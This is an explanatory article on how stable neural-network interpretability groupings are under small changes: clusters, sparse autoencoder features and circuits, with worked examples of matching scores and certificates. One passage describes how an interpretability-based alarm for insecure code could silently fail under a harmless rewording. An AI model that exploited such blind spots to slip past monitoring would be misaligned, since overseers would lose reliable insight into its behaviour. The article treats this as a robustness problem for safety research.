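# Stability of Feature Groupings Under Small Changes to Neural Network Activations

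## Activations, features, clusters and circuits

A neural network computes its output in stages, and each stage produces a list of numbers that the next stage takes as input. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, sort these numbers into groups. They collect inputs that produce similar numbers, find patterns that recur across many inputs, or identify parts of the network that work together on a task. They then name the groups ("legal text", say, or "the part that does addition") and reason from them as if they were facts about the network. The reliability of that reasoning depends partly on whether the groupings are stable. A grouping is stable if it persists when the numbers change by amounts too small to meaningfully affect the network's output.

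### Activations and the residual stream

An *activation* is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. Language models work on tokens (words or pieces of words), so each of their activations belongs to one token at one layer.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers copy information from one token's vector to another's, while multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers transform each token's vector separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the *residual stream*. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its output to the stream, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier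 layers. The stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

The individual numbers in the stream have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space and the weight matrices to match would leave the network's behavior unchanged. The stream also has little room for the information it carries. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1. Reading an activation one number at a time is therefore unlikely to reveal much, so researchers use tools that look for structure across many activations at once.

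### Clusters of activations

The simplest such tool sorts activations into piles of similar vectors. Inputs in the same pile are inputs to which the network, at that layer, responds in much the same way. The usual algorithm is k-means, where k is the number of piles and the analyst chooses it in advance:

1. Pick k starting points, for instance k of the activations at random, as provisional centres.
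2. Assign every activation to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the activations assigned to it, and repeat from step 2 until the assignments stop changing.

No round increases the total squared distance between the activations and their centres, so the procedure always stops, but the final centres can depend on the starting ones. The final centres divide the space into cells with flat boundaries, and a new activation gets the label of the cell it falls in.

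Researchers have used this kind of grouping on language models for years. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) summarises work by Dalvi and colleagues (2022), who found 1,000 clusters in the activations of BERT, a 110-million-parameter model, and published labels for 183 of them.

Clusters may not match human categories. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) compares k-means clusters with human emotion labels, setting k to the number of labels, and warns that poor agreement does not show that the network lacks the information. A pattern can be present in every activation without the activations forming separate clusters. The study therefore also trains linear classifiers on the same activations to find a direction that separates the labels.

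*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) classes clustering as a "primitive" explanation of a network. The cluster stands in for the network's behaviour on everything in it. This is a testable claim, but it doesn't show the causal steps from input to output.

### Sparse autoencoder features

k-means puts each activation in exactly one pile. That is awkward for a French legal document, which is both French and legal. The alternative is to treat an activation as a sum of several ingredients.

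*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small language model in which a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. This works because only a few concepts are present at any one time. If this is right, it makes sense to look for a large dictionary of directions from which any activation can be rebuilt using only a few at a time.

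A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns such a dictionary. It has two halves. For an activation h, the encoder computes a code z, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation ĥ of the original:

z = s(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and s is a function that sets most entries of the code z to zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one *feature*, and the corresponding column of W_dec is that feature's direction, called its *decoder vector*. The second equation therefore adds each active feature's decoder vector, multiplied by the feature's strength, to b_dec.

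Training adjusts the weights over a very large number of activations to make this loss small:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty S on codes with too much in them, and λ sets how heavily it counts. The two pull against each other, since using more features makes reconstruction easier. (Many recipes add a further term to revive "dead" features, which have stopped firing on anything.)

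A feature also defines a group of inputs, those on which it fires (has a strength above zero). Unlike clusters, these groups can overlap. The dictionaries can be very large. Bricken and colleagues concentrated on one with 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million features on the residual stream of GPT-4.

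### Three encoders

SAEs differ mainly in the function s. The encoder computes a score for every feature, W_enc h + b_enc, then applies s to select which scores to keep.

ReLU, the original choice, keeps every positive score and zeroes the rest. It is usually paired with an L1 penalty, the sum of all the strengths. L1 is convenient for training, but it makes training systematically shrink the strengths. Suppose λ is 0.1 and an activation contains a single feature at strength 3, with a decoder vector of length 1. Recording the true strength gives zero error and a penalty of 0.3. Recording 2.95 gives an error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.295, for a slightly lower total of 0.2975.

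TopK keeps the k highest scores and zeroes the rest. (This k is unrelated to the k in k-means.) The encoder enforces sparsity directly, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty, and Gao and colleagues list avoiding shrinkage among TopK's advantages. The drawback is that the number of active features is fixed, as *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) notes. Whether a feature stays active also depends on the other features' scores.

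JumpReLU gives each feature its own positive threshold θ. Scores below θ become zero and scores above it pass through unchanged, so the output jumps from 0 to θ at the threshold. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*, with a penalty that counts the active features (the L0 penalty), which also avoids shrinkage. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, they found reconstructions at least as good as TopK's at the same sparsity, and human and automated raters found features from the two kinds of SAE about equally interpretable.

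### One activation, two tools

In a toy network whose activations have only three numbers, a token in a French legal document might produce h = (3, 1, 0.2). Each tool would describe this activation differently.

An analyst has run k-means on this layer and obtained centres at (4, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 4). The squared distances from h to these centres are 2.04, 13.04 and 24.44, so k-means gives h a single label, cluster 1. If cluster 1 holds mostly legal documents, the analyst reads h as "legal text", and the label doesn't record that the text is French.

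Suppose an SAE has four features, with decoder vectors (1, 0, 0) for legal text, (0, 1, 0) for French, (0, 0, 1) for dates and (0, −0.6, 0.8) for recipes. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same four vectors and all offsets are zero. The scores for h are then 3, 1, 0.2 and −0.44. The table gives the resulting codes for h and for a similar token, with activation (3, 0, 0.2), in an English legal document.

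| Encoder | French legal text (3, 1, 0.2) | English legal text (3, 0, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | legal 3, French 1, dates 0.2 | legal 3, dates 0.2, recipes 0.16 |
| TopK, k = 2 | legal 3, French 1 | legal 3, dates 0.2 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 for every feature | legal 3, French 1 | legal 3 |

With TopK, the decoder rebuilds the French token as 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 0) = (3, 1, 0), with a squared error of 0.04. k-means puts both tokens in cluster 1, whereas every version of the SAE separates them. The SAEs differ, however, in which features they activate for the English token. TopK keeps two features, so it also activates "dates" weakly, and ReLU weakly activates both "dates" and "recipes".

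A good reconstruction does not settle which of these descriptions is right. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could rebuild every activation perfectly and still have no interesting structure at all, since it could simply hold a separate feature for every direction. Nor does squared error track what the network uses. When they substituted their 16-million-feature SAE's reconstructions for GPT-4's own activations, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they took the appearance of similar features in different models as a sign of the former. (Retraining an SAE from a different random start can also change the dictionary, which complicates the matter.)

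### Clusters of features, and circuits

Nobody can read 16 million features one at a time, so researchers group the features too. *ConceptViz* (2025), a visual tool for exploring SAEs, sorts features by meaning into 10, 30 and 90 clusters. It uses hierarchical clustering, which starts with each feature in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the spread within groups. The clusters are built from the SAE's dictionary of features, so an error in the features carries over into the clusters.

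Other groupings of features depend on the prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how an 18-layer language model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features fired on the word "Digital", each for a different spelling or context. These differences were irrelevant for this prompt, as all three features mattered only because the word begins with D, so the researchers merged them into one "supernode". They tried to automate the merging, for example by clustering decoder vectors, but found no automatic method that covered all the groupings they needed, so they drew the supernodes by hand.

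The researchers used supernodes to help describe a *circuit*, a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researchers, produces a particular behaviour. The components can be whole attention layers, single neurons or features. Here they were features from a relative of the SAE that imitates the MLP layers' outputs. In the acronym circuit, features for each word feed features for its first letter, and those feed a group that promotes "DAG". To make the diagram readable, the researchers first discarded the parts with the least influence on the output, which typically removed about nine nodes in ten and lost about a fifth of the behaviour explained. They then tested the diagram by suppressing the features for "Digital" or for "Analytics". Either change weakened the group for "say DA_", as they expected from the diagram.

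Tests of this kind make a circuit a stronger claim than a cluster, because proposing a circuit means predicting what should happen when someone changes one of its parts. But they do not guarantee a unique explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a case in which two teams analysed the same algorithmic task and gave explanations of the same model that seemed valid but described contradictory mechanisms.

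### What depends on a grouping

The concern that an explanation might change while the network's behaviour stays the same predates SAEs. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed that saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an image classifier's decision, could change drastically when an image was altered without changing its predicted label. Even random changes of plus or minus 8 to each pixel left less than 30% overlap, on average, between the 1,000 most salient pixels before and after. The researchers held that each map correctly measured the network's sensitivity at its own image, and attributed the instability to how sharply that sensitivity varied between images.

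Groupings of activations face the same difficulty, and more depends on them. Bricken and colleagues list watching for a specific feature among the uses of a good dictionary, and speculate about features relevant to safety. Suppose a developer finds a feature that fires when a model writes insecure code and builds an alarm on it. If a harmless rewording of the request, or a rounding difference between two computers, stops the feature from firing while the model still writes the same code, the alarm fails without anyone noticing. If the developer later retrains the SAE and no feature in the new dictionary fires on the same inputs, the old label refers to nothing in that dictionary, and any safety claim based on it needs new evidence.

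## What it means for a grouping to stay the same

The alarm for insecure code could fail while its SAE stays the same or after the SAE is retrained. People call both problems instability, but an SAE can have either one without the other. Before claiming that a grouping is stable, a researcher has to choose what to change, whether to keep the trained tool or train a new one, and how to score the similarity of the results.

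### What to change

Statisticians who study clustering have drawn random subsamples of the data, added noise to every point, or projected the points at random into fewer dimensions, as von Luxburg describes in *Clustering stability* (2010). With a neural network, a researcher can also alter the activations directly, reword the inputs that produce them, collect them from a different sample of text, change the *seed* (the number that sets the random choices of a training run), or change the network's weights.

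Results for one kind of change may not hold for another. For example, training an SAE with a new random seed doesn't change the activations, but it can change the SAE's dictionary more than rounding all the activations does.

The size of the change matters too. Von Luxburg warns that a large change can destroy the structure the clustering should find. If the change is too small, the algorithm returns the same result every time, so the stability is trivial. She adds that this trade-off is hard to quantify in practice.

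### Keeping the tool or fitting a new one

A *fixed-tool test* keeps the trained clustering or SAE and changes only its input activations. A *refit test* reruns the clustering, SAE training or circuit search on changed data and compares the new result with the old one.

In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) ran both tests on the same activations. Training an SAE requires storing an enormous number of activations, so engineers would like to compress them. Yeung took activations from GPT-2 small, an early language model, and rounded them from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which keeps about three significant digits.

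For the fixed-tool test, Yeung applied an SAE trained on the original activations to the rounded ones. The correlation between each feature's original and new strengths averaged 0.99997, and no feature fell below 0.9. For the refit test, Yeung trained a new SAE on the rounded activations, with the same seed and the same tokens in the same order. An old feature counted as surviving if its strengths correlated above 0.9 with those of some new feature, and only 60.6% did. Training can amplify a tiny difference because it takes thousands of steps that each build on the one before, whereas a trained SAE applies one short calculation to each activation.

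Conversely, a token can fail the fixed-tool test even if every retraining finds exactly the same features. In the toy SAE with TopK, the English legal token (3, 0, 0.2) activated "legal" and "dates" but not "recipes", which scored 0.16 against 0.2 for "dates". If the activation shifts to (3, −0.1, 0.2), "recipes" rises to 0.22 and replaces "dates". The token's *margin*, the distance between a score and the point at which the selection would change, was only 0.04.

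The choice of test depends on the purpose. Yeung recommends the fixed-tool test for people who only run an existing SAE over compressed activations. An alarm built on one trained SAE is a similar case. Someone who claims that a layer "has" a feature for insecure code also needs the refit test, because the feature may be an accident of one training run.

### Stable groupings can still be wrong

An algorithm that puts every activation in one cluster is perfectly stable but uninformative. Von Luxburg gives a less obvious example. Suppose the data form three clusters, two of them close together, and an analyst asks k-means for two. If the algorithm always finds its best solution, it merges the close pair every time, so the result is stable even though the number of clusters is wrong. If the three clusters were equally far apart, no merger would be clearly better than the others, and the result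 would vary from sample to sample.

Checking correctness requires data whose true features are known. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, built such data from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. They scored the agreement between two trained SAEs and, separately, an SAE's agreement with the true features. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the true features and standard SAEs scored 0.63, and agreement between runs followed the same trend. The researchers therefore propose agreement between runs as a stand-in for correctness when the true features are unknown. But they had given these SAEs the right dictionary size and the TopK SAEs the right number of active features, which nobody can do for a language model.

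Whether a grouping is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network actually uses, is a separate question. Two features can point in nearly the same direction, yet removing them can have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have similar decoder vectors and how many pass a test of their effects on the output. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share of pairs that passed the effects test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

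An unstable grouping can still support a useful conclusion. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks that solve physics equations. SAEs trained with different seeds learned quite different features, with an average similarity of about 0.35 after matching. But a measure of how localised the causal effects were stayed stable when the researchers retrained the networks themselves. The two results are not fully comparable, because the first varied the SAE's seed and the second the network's. Still, a researcher who only needs the localisation result may not need the same dictionary each time.

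### Scoring clusters and circuits

The *Rand index* is the fraction of item pairs on which two clusterings agree, meaning that both keep the pair together or both separate it. Suppose k-means first sorts six tokens into {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, and a rerun moves only token 3, giving {1,2} and {3,4,5,6}. Of the 15 pairs, 4 are together in both clusterings and 6 are separate in both, so the Rand index is 10/15, or 0.67.

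Unrelated clusterings would also agree on many pairs. The *adjusted Rand index* (ARI) corrects for this by counting the pairs that both clusterings keep together and comparing that count with chance:

ARI = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

The observed count is 4. The original clustering keeps 6 pairs together and the rerun keeps 7, so if someone shuffled the tokens without changing the cluster sizes, the two would share 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 pairs on average. The formula takes the average of 6 and 7, which is 6.5, as the maximum. This gives

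ARI = (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32

An adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 1 means that the clusterings are identical, and 0 is the level expected by chance. The correction for chance matters most when there are many clusters. Dalvi and colleagues, for example, used 1,000 for BERT. Two random clusterings of a large dataset into 1,000 equal groups agree on about 99.8% of pairs, because both separate nearly every pair. Their unadjusted Rand index would be about 0.998, while their ARI would be close to 0.

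Von Luxburg uses a third score in her theoretical work, the minimal matching distance, which is the share of items that change cluster after the best possible renaming of the clusters. For the six tokens it is 1/6, so 83% of them stay in place, while the same rerun has a Rand index of 0.67 and an ARI of 0.32. A figure for "agreement" is therefore hard to interpret unless the score is named.

All of these scores need two clusterings of the same items. If a refit test uses different samples, the researcher can either compare only the items in both samples or extend each clustering to the other sample's items. Extending a k-means clustering is easy because its cells cover the whole space.

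Researchers can compare two circuits with the *Jaccard index*, the size of the overlap of two sets divided by the size of their union. Replacing 20 of a circuit's 100 edges with new ones leaves 80 shared edges in a union of 120, so the index falls by a third, from 1 to about 0.67.

### Matching features between dictionaries

Retrained SAEs list their features in no particular order, so a researcher has to pair the features before comparing them. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two decoder vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. (Many studies ignore the sign, so that opposite directions also count as a match.)

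*Best-match* scoring takes each feature in one dictionary and finds the most similar feature in the other. Several features can share the same match. *One-to-one matching* uses each feature at most once, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Song and colleagues divide that total by the number of pairs to get their score:

score = (1/n) × max over one-to-one pairings of Σ |cos(a, b)|

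Here a and b are the decoder vectors in each pair and n is the number of pairs. The two rules can disagree. Suppose one dictionary has two similar features, a₁ and a₂, where the other has only one close counterpart, b₁:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| a₂ | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Best-match scoring pairs both a₁ and a₂ with b₁, for an average of 0.925. One-to-one matching uses the pairing with the larger total, which is 0.30 + 0.90 = 1.20 rather than 0.95 + 0.20 = 1.15, for an average of 0.60. This gives a₁ a partner at 0.30 even though it is almost identical to b₁. Best-match scoring therefore doesn't reveal that one dictionary has split a feature in two, while one-to-one matching can make a feature seem to be missing from the other dictionary when a close match exists.

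The choice between best matches and one-to-one matching doesn't always make much difference. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) used best matches, then repeated the comparison with one-to-one matching. The two sets of matched features had a Jaccard index of 0.978.

A study also needs a *matching threshold*, the similarity above which two features count as the same. Many studies use 0.7 but apply it differently. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) labels a feature stable if it has a match in every other run and unstable if it has a match in none. It leaves features that match in only some runs unlabeled and excludes them when training a classifier to tell stable features from unstable ones. Another approach is to estimate each feature's reappearance probability, the chance that an independently trained SAE contains a match. *Stable and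 Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the share of features with a match above 0.7. It also reports a stricter count, which includes a feature only if the encoder and decoder give the same pairing and both similarities exceed 0.7.

These choices help explain why published figures can seem to conflict. Song and colleagues report a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. Yeung, also using TopK SAEs, found that only 23.0% of features reappeared when the seed changed. The 0.80 is an average similarity, while the 23.0% is the share of features that meet a strict cutoff. The studies also differ in how they train the SAEs and which features they count. Yeung includes only features that fire on more than 0.1% of the test tokens, which make up about 40% of the dictionary.

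### Chance baselines and no-change controls

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated groupings would score. For circuits, that baseline depends on how many edges the network has. Two random 100-edge circuits in a network with 1,000 edges share about 10 edges, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.05. In a network with only 200 edges, they share about 50, and the index rises to about 0.33.

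How closely dictionary features match by chance also depends on the number of features and dimensions. In the 8-dimensional setting that Song and colleagues used, a feature's best match among 16 random directions typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.68, just below the usual threshold. With 12,288 random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the figure is only about 0.15.

Real activations are not spread evenly in all directions, so it is better to build the baseline from the data. For clusters, von Luxburg describes scrambling each dimension of the data separately, which breaks up the clusters, and then dividing the instability on the real data by that on the scrambled data. Without some correction, comparisons between different numbers of clusters can mislead, because instability tends to grow with the number of clusters even when the data have no clusters. In her experience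 the correction often changes nothing, though she says she has not studied this thoroughly. For SAE features, Yeung used a shuffle control and found that chance matches added at most 0.06 percentage points.

A *no-change control* repeats the whole procedure on identical data with the same seed. If the result differs, something other than the intended change is affecting it, such as the order in which a processor adds numbers. Yeung's control reproduced the original SAE exactly, with 100% of features surviving. Only 60.6% survived rounding, so the rounding must have caused that loss. Fewer still, 23.0%, survived a new seed. Yeung argues that the survival percentage means little without such controls for comparison.

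### How a threshold can create instability

A feature that shifts only slightly can fall below the threshold for counting as the same. In another of Yeung's refit tests, which changed one stored number in a million by the smallest possible step, 70.5% of features survived at a correlation threshold of 0.9. At a threshold of 0.7, 89.8% survived, so most of the features lost at 0.9 had only shifted.

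*When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* (Tajfar and Tajfar, 2026), a preprint by two independent researchers, examines this problem in detail. AI agents drafted the proofs, experiment code and text, and a separate AI agent reviewed the proofs. No human mathematician besides the two researchers has checked the proofs. The experiments use toy models, synthetic dictionaries and small trained dictionaries, so they show how the scores behave but not how unstable SAEs are on real language models.

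In one experiment, the researchers generated data from 384 true features in 100 dimensions and trained a 1,024-feature SAE on the data with each of three seeds. They counted a true feature as "recovered" if its cosine with some decoder vector was at or above a threshold. Their main threshold was 0.927, high enough that one decoder vector could not match two true features. The table shows the results after 10,000 training steps.

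| Seed | Recovered at 0.8 | Recovered at 0.9 | Recovered at 0.927 | Area under recovery curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 64.1% | 25.0% | 0.9017 |
| 1 | 98.2% | 68.8% | 33.1% | 0.9067 |
| 2 | 97.4% | 64.3% | 21.9% | 0.9013 |

At the threshold of 0.927, 55.47% of the true features changed status across the three seeds, meaning that only one or two of the three SAEs recovered them. The last column gives the area under the recovery curve, which plots the share of features recovered at every threshold from 0 to 1. This area doesn't depend on a chosen threshold and equals the average best cosine. It moved by at most 0.0054 across the seeds. Since the average was about 0.90, many features sat close to 0.927, where a slight difference could change whether they counted as recovered.

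The threshold also exaggerated changes during training. Between steps 5,000 and 10,000, the area fell from about 0.93 to 0.90, while the share recovered at the 0.927 threshold fell from around two-thirds to between 22% and 33%.

The area is an average, so gains for some features can cancel losses for others. The same can happen with the recovery rate. The SAEs with seeds 0 and 2 differed by only 12 in the number of features they recovered, but 134 features were recovered by only one of the two. A researcher has to compare the scores feature by feature to see these differences.

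### A measure that jumps

Some measures jump even when nobody has chosen a threshold. Researchers who study superposition use *feature dimensionality* to estimate how much of a dimension a network devotes to one feature. If W_i is the vector for feature i, and Ŵ_i is the same vector scaled to length 1, then

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

The sum covers all features, including i. A feature scores 1 if it overlaps with no other feature, and overlap lowers the score. If the network has not learned the feature at all, W_i is zero, and the score is set to 0 by convention.

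If two features in a plane have vectors W₁ = (0, η) and W₂ = (1, 0), they are at right angles, so D₁ = η²/η² = 1 for any nonzero η. When η reaches zero, D₁ drops to 0. Adding a third feature at (0, 1) removes the jump, because D₁ becomes η²/(η² + 1), which shrinks smoothly to 0. Tajfar and Tajfar show that, in general, the measure jumps exactly where a feature's vector is zero and some direction is at right angles to all the other features.

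One way to handle very short vectors is to ignore them, but that brings back a threshold. The dimensionalities in the researchers' toy models should add up to roughly the number of dimensions. When they ignored vectors shorter than 0.2, the total for one model fell 24.8% short. When they counted every vector, it was within 0.3%. Their alternative is to add a small positive constant λ, called a *ridge term*, to the denominator:

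D̃_i = ‖W_i‖² / (Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)² + λ)

With λ = 0.01, the isolated feature in the plane scores 0.99 when its vector has length 1, 0.5 at length 0.1 and 0.0001 at length 0.001. The jump has gone. The researchers also prove a limit on how fast the new score can move:

change in D̃_i ≤ (3√3/(8√λ) + R/(4λ)) × change in W

R is the size of the larger of the two weight matrices. The sizes of both these matrices and the change in W are measured as the most that each can stretch a vector of length 1. A larger λ makes the score steadier but lowers it. In 12 toy models, the total stayed above 90% of the number of dimensions for every λ in a range the researchers had chosen in advance. At ten times the top of that range, it fell to about 50%. The researcher still has to choose λ, but the score changes gradually with λ.

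### Certificates

A *certificate* is a condition that guarantees a verdict will survive a given change. The one for recovered features rests on a short calculation. Let v be the direction of a true feature and let a be the decoder vector that matches it, both of length 1, so that their cosine is a · v. If retraining moves a to a′, also of length 1, then

|a · v − a′ · v| = |(a − a′) · v| ≤ ‖a − a′‖ × ‖v‖ = ‖a − a′‖

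The inequality holds because the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The cosine therefore moves no more than the decoder vector does. If a feature scores 0.83 and the threshold is 0.70, its margin is 0.13, and it still counts as recovered after any movement under 0.13 (about 7 degrees). A larger movement may or may not change the verdict, since the vector could circle around v without getting further from it. (Work on certified circuits seeks similar guarantees for the components of a circuit.)

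Certifying that a feature will stay unrecovered is harder because a different decoder vector might move close enough to match it. The researcher therefore has to limit the movement of every vector that could.

Tajfar and Tajfar found no wrong certificates in their tests. On synthetic dictionaries, the basic certificate confirmed 141 recovered features when nothing changed and 127 when each decoder vector moved by about 0.01. It confirmed none when the movement was about 0.1, because a cosine cannot exceed 1, so no feature has a margin above 0.073 at a threshold of 0.927. At this larger movement, a version that measures movement in angles still confirmed 96.5 features on average, because the cosine changes slowly when two vectors are nearly aligned.

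The certificates were uninformative for trained dictionaries. They confirmed no recovered feature between SAEs with different seeds, or even between steps 5,000 and 10,000 of the same run. Over those 5,000 steps, the decoder vectors near a true feature typically moved by 21 or 22 degrees, while the typical margin was only 3 to 4.5 degrees. The certificates also need both dictionaries as input, so they can check a retrained SAE but can't predict whether a feature will survive the next retraining.

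## Which changes to activations are negligible

A certificate covers changes up to a stated size. Every stability test needs a similar limit, because the researcher has to decide which changes should leave a grouping unchanged. Researchers usually call these changes "negligible", but they use the word in at least four senses. It can mean that a change is small relative to the activation's length, is too small for the number format to record, does not affect the network's output, or does not affect the meaning of the text.

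### Four senses that come apart

Half-precision rounding moves each number by at most about 0.05%, so the format can easily represent a change of 1% of an activation's length, even though that change is small. Rounding can distort or erase smaller changes, so *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026), which perturbs the state of a training run rather than activations, measures each change after storing the result in the number format actually used.

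The size of a change to an activation is a poor guide to its effect on the output. In *Chaos in reason* (2026), changes of magnitude 0.00025 to 0.0005 made a 1.5-billion-parameter model's written reasoning diverge, even though the model always chose the most likely next token. By contrast, in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024), rotating activations in GPT-2 small barely changed the prediction until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves an activation by 68% of its own length.

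A change below numerical precision can matter too. If the two most likely next tokens score 10.001 and 10.000, half-precision rounding makes the scores equal, and the choice between the tokens becomes arbitrary. If the tokens are "safe" and "unsafe", the rounding can change the meaning of the answer.

Keeping the meaning doesn't guarantee the same output either. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-32B on multiple-choice questions and on six rewrites of each, made, for example, by rearranging sentences or adding distracting material. Of 2,394 rewrites of questions the model had answered correctly, 193 (8%) led to a wrong answer. Some of these rewrites may have changed the task, since the researchers did not assume that all of them preserved it. They also point out that a rewrite can change the activations a lot without changing the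 answer. Texts with different meanings can also lead to the same output. For example, "The capital of France is" and "The Eiffel Tower stands in" both lead to "Paris".

For groupings meant to explain a network's behavior, the effect on the output is usually the most relevant of the four. Judging whether that effect is negligible still requires a measure and a cutoff, because almost any change alters the predicted probabilities a little. A common measure is the *KL divergence*, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as they become more different. If a network was certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.5 means the token's probability has fallen to about 61%.

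### Random and worst-case changes

Two changes of equal length can have very different effects. Suppose a researcher adds independent random noise n, with standard deviation s, to each of an activation's d numbers. The squared length of the noise is a sum of d squares that average s², so its length is about s√d. Its movement along one fixed direction u, a vector of length 1, is

u · n = u₁n₁ + u₂n₂ + … + u_d n_d

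with variance s²(u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d²) = s². The noise therefore moves the activation by only about s in that direction, because most of its length lies in directions at right angles to u. A worst-case change of the same length points straight along u and moves the activation by the full s√d. That is 28 times as far in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, and 64 times as far in a model with 4,096.

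Suppose a feature in GPT-2 small has an encoder vector of length 1 and a margin of 0.1. Noise with s = 0.01 has a length of about 0.28 but typically moves the feature's score by 0.01, a tenth of the margin. A change of length 0.11 directly toward the boundary would cross it. Noise is more likely to cross some feature's boundary when the dictionary is large, but it still moves scores much less than a worst-case change of the same length. With 12,288 features in evenly spread directions, noise moves the most affected score by about 4s, while the worst-case change moves a score by 28s.

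The network also responds more to changes in some directions than in others. *JIVE* (2026), a study of image generators, found that random changes generally did not alter the image meaningfully, because much of their length lay in directions that barely affect the model's output. Hu and colleagues also found that direction mattered in Qwen3-32B. For 27 rewordings that had caused wrong answers, they shifted the output of one attention component along the difference between the original and reworded versions. This restored the right answer in 13 cases, while random shifts of the same size restored it in none of 108 attempts.

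A grouping that is stable under random noise may still fail under a much smaller change in a direction it is sensitive to. Rewording the input and other natural changes shift activations in ways that are neither random nor worst-case, so noise tests don't show how a grouping will behave under them.

### Activation plateaus

The 40-degree result is an example of an *activation plateau*, a region around a real activation in which small changes barely alter the network's output. Researchers look for plateaus as follows:

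1. Run the network on a short text and record the last token's activation at an early layer.
2. Choose a direction and move the activation along it in small steps.
3. After each step, put the changed activation back into the network and run the remaining layers.
4. Compare the prediction, or the activation at a late layer, with the original.

Many experiments rotate the activation so that its length stays the same. If a is the activation and d is a direction of length 1 at right angles to it, then rotating a by an angle α gives

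a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ d

Heimersheim and Mendel used 10-token texts and compared real activations with random ones that had the same mean and covariance. As the change to an activation grew, KL divergence stayed low before rising around real activations, but rose immediately around random ones. The comparison matters because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a very small change, so its curve starts flat for any smooth network. The distance between late-layer activations also showed plateaus, even though its curve doesn't automatically start flat.

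Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved gradually from one prompt's activation to another's. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in", the output of a small Qwen2 model stayed nearly constant, jumped, then stayed nearly constant again. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a fairly even rate, which the researchers took to mean that similar prompts share a stable region. In untrained models, the output changed at a nearly even rate for all prompts, and the jumps became sharper with training and model size. They reported similar results for several other model families except Gemma, although later experiments found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

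Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) showed in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge* that the flat stretch and the jump build up over many layers in GPT-2 Large. To illustrate, let x be the position between two prompts, with 0 at the first and 1 at the second, and suppose each layer changes x to 3x² − 2x³. An activation that starts at 0.3 moves to 0.22, 0.12, 0.04 and then 0.005, so after four layers it is almost at the first prompt. One that starts at 0.7 ends at 0.995. Only activations near 0.5 stay between the two, and small differences there grow with every layer.

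Shinkle and Heimersheim traced the effect to the MLP layers. When they fixed the MLP outputs at their average over the path, the plateaus disappeared, while fixing the attention outputs made little difference. A version of the model without layer normalization, a step that rescales activations, had almost identical plateaus.

### Early comparisons of directions

If networks compute with features, a change concentrated on a few features should leave the plateau of nearly constant output sooner than one spread over many. In 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel tested this by moving activations either towards other real activations or towards random activations with a matching mean and covariance. The difference between two real activations should consist of relatively few features. The output changed sooner when they moved towards real activations.

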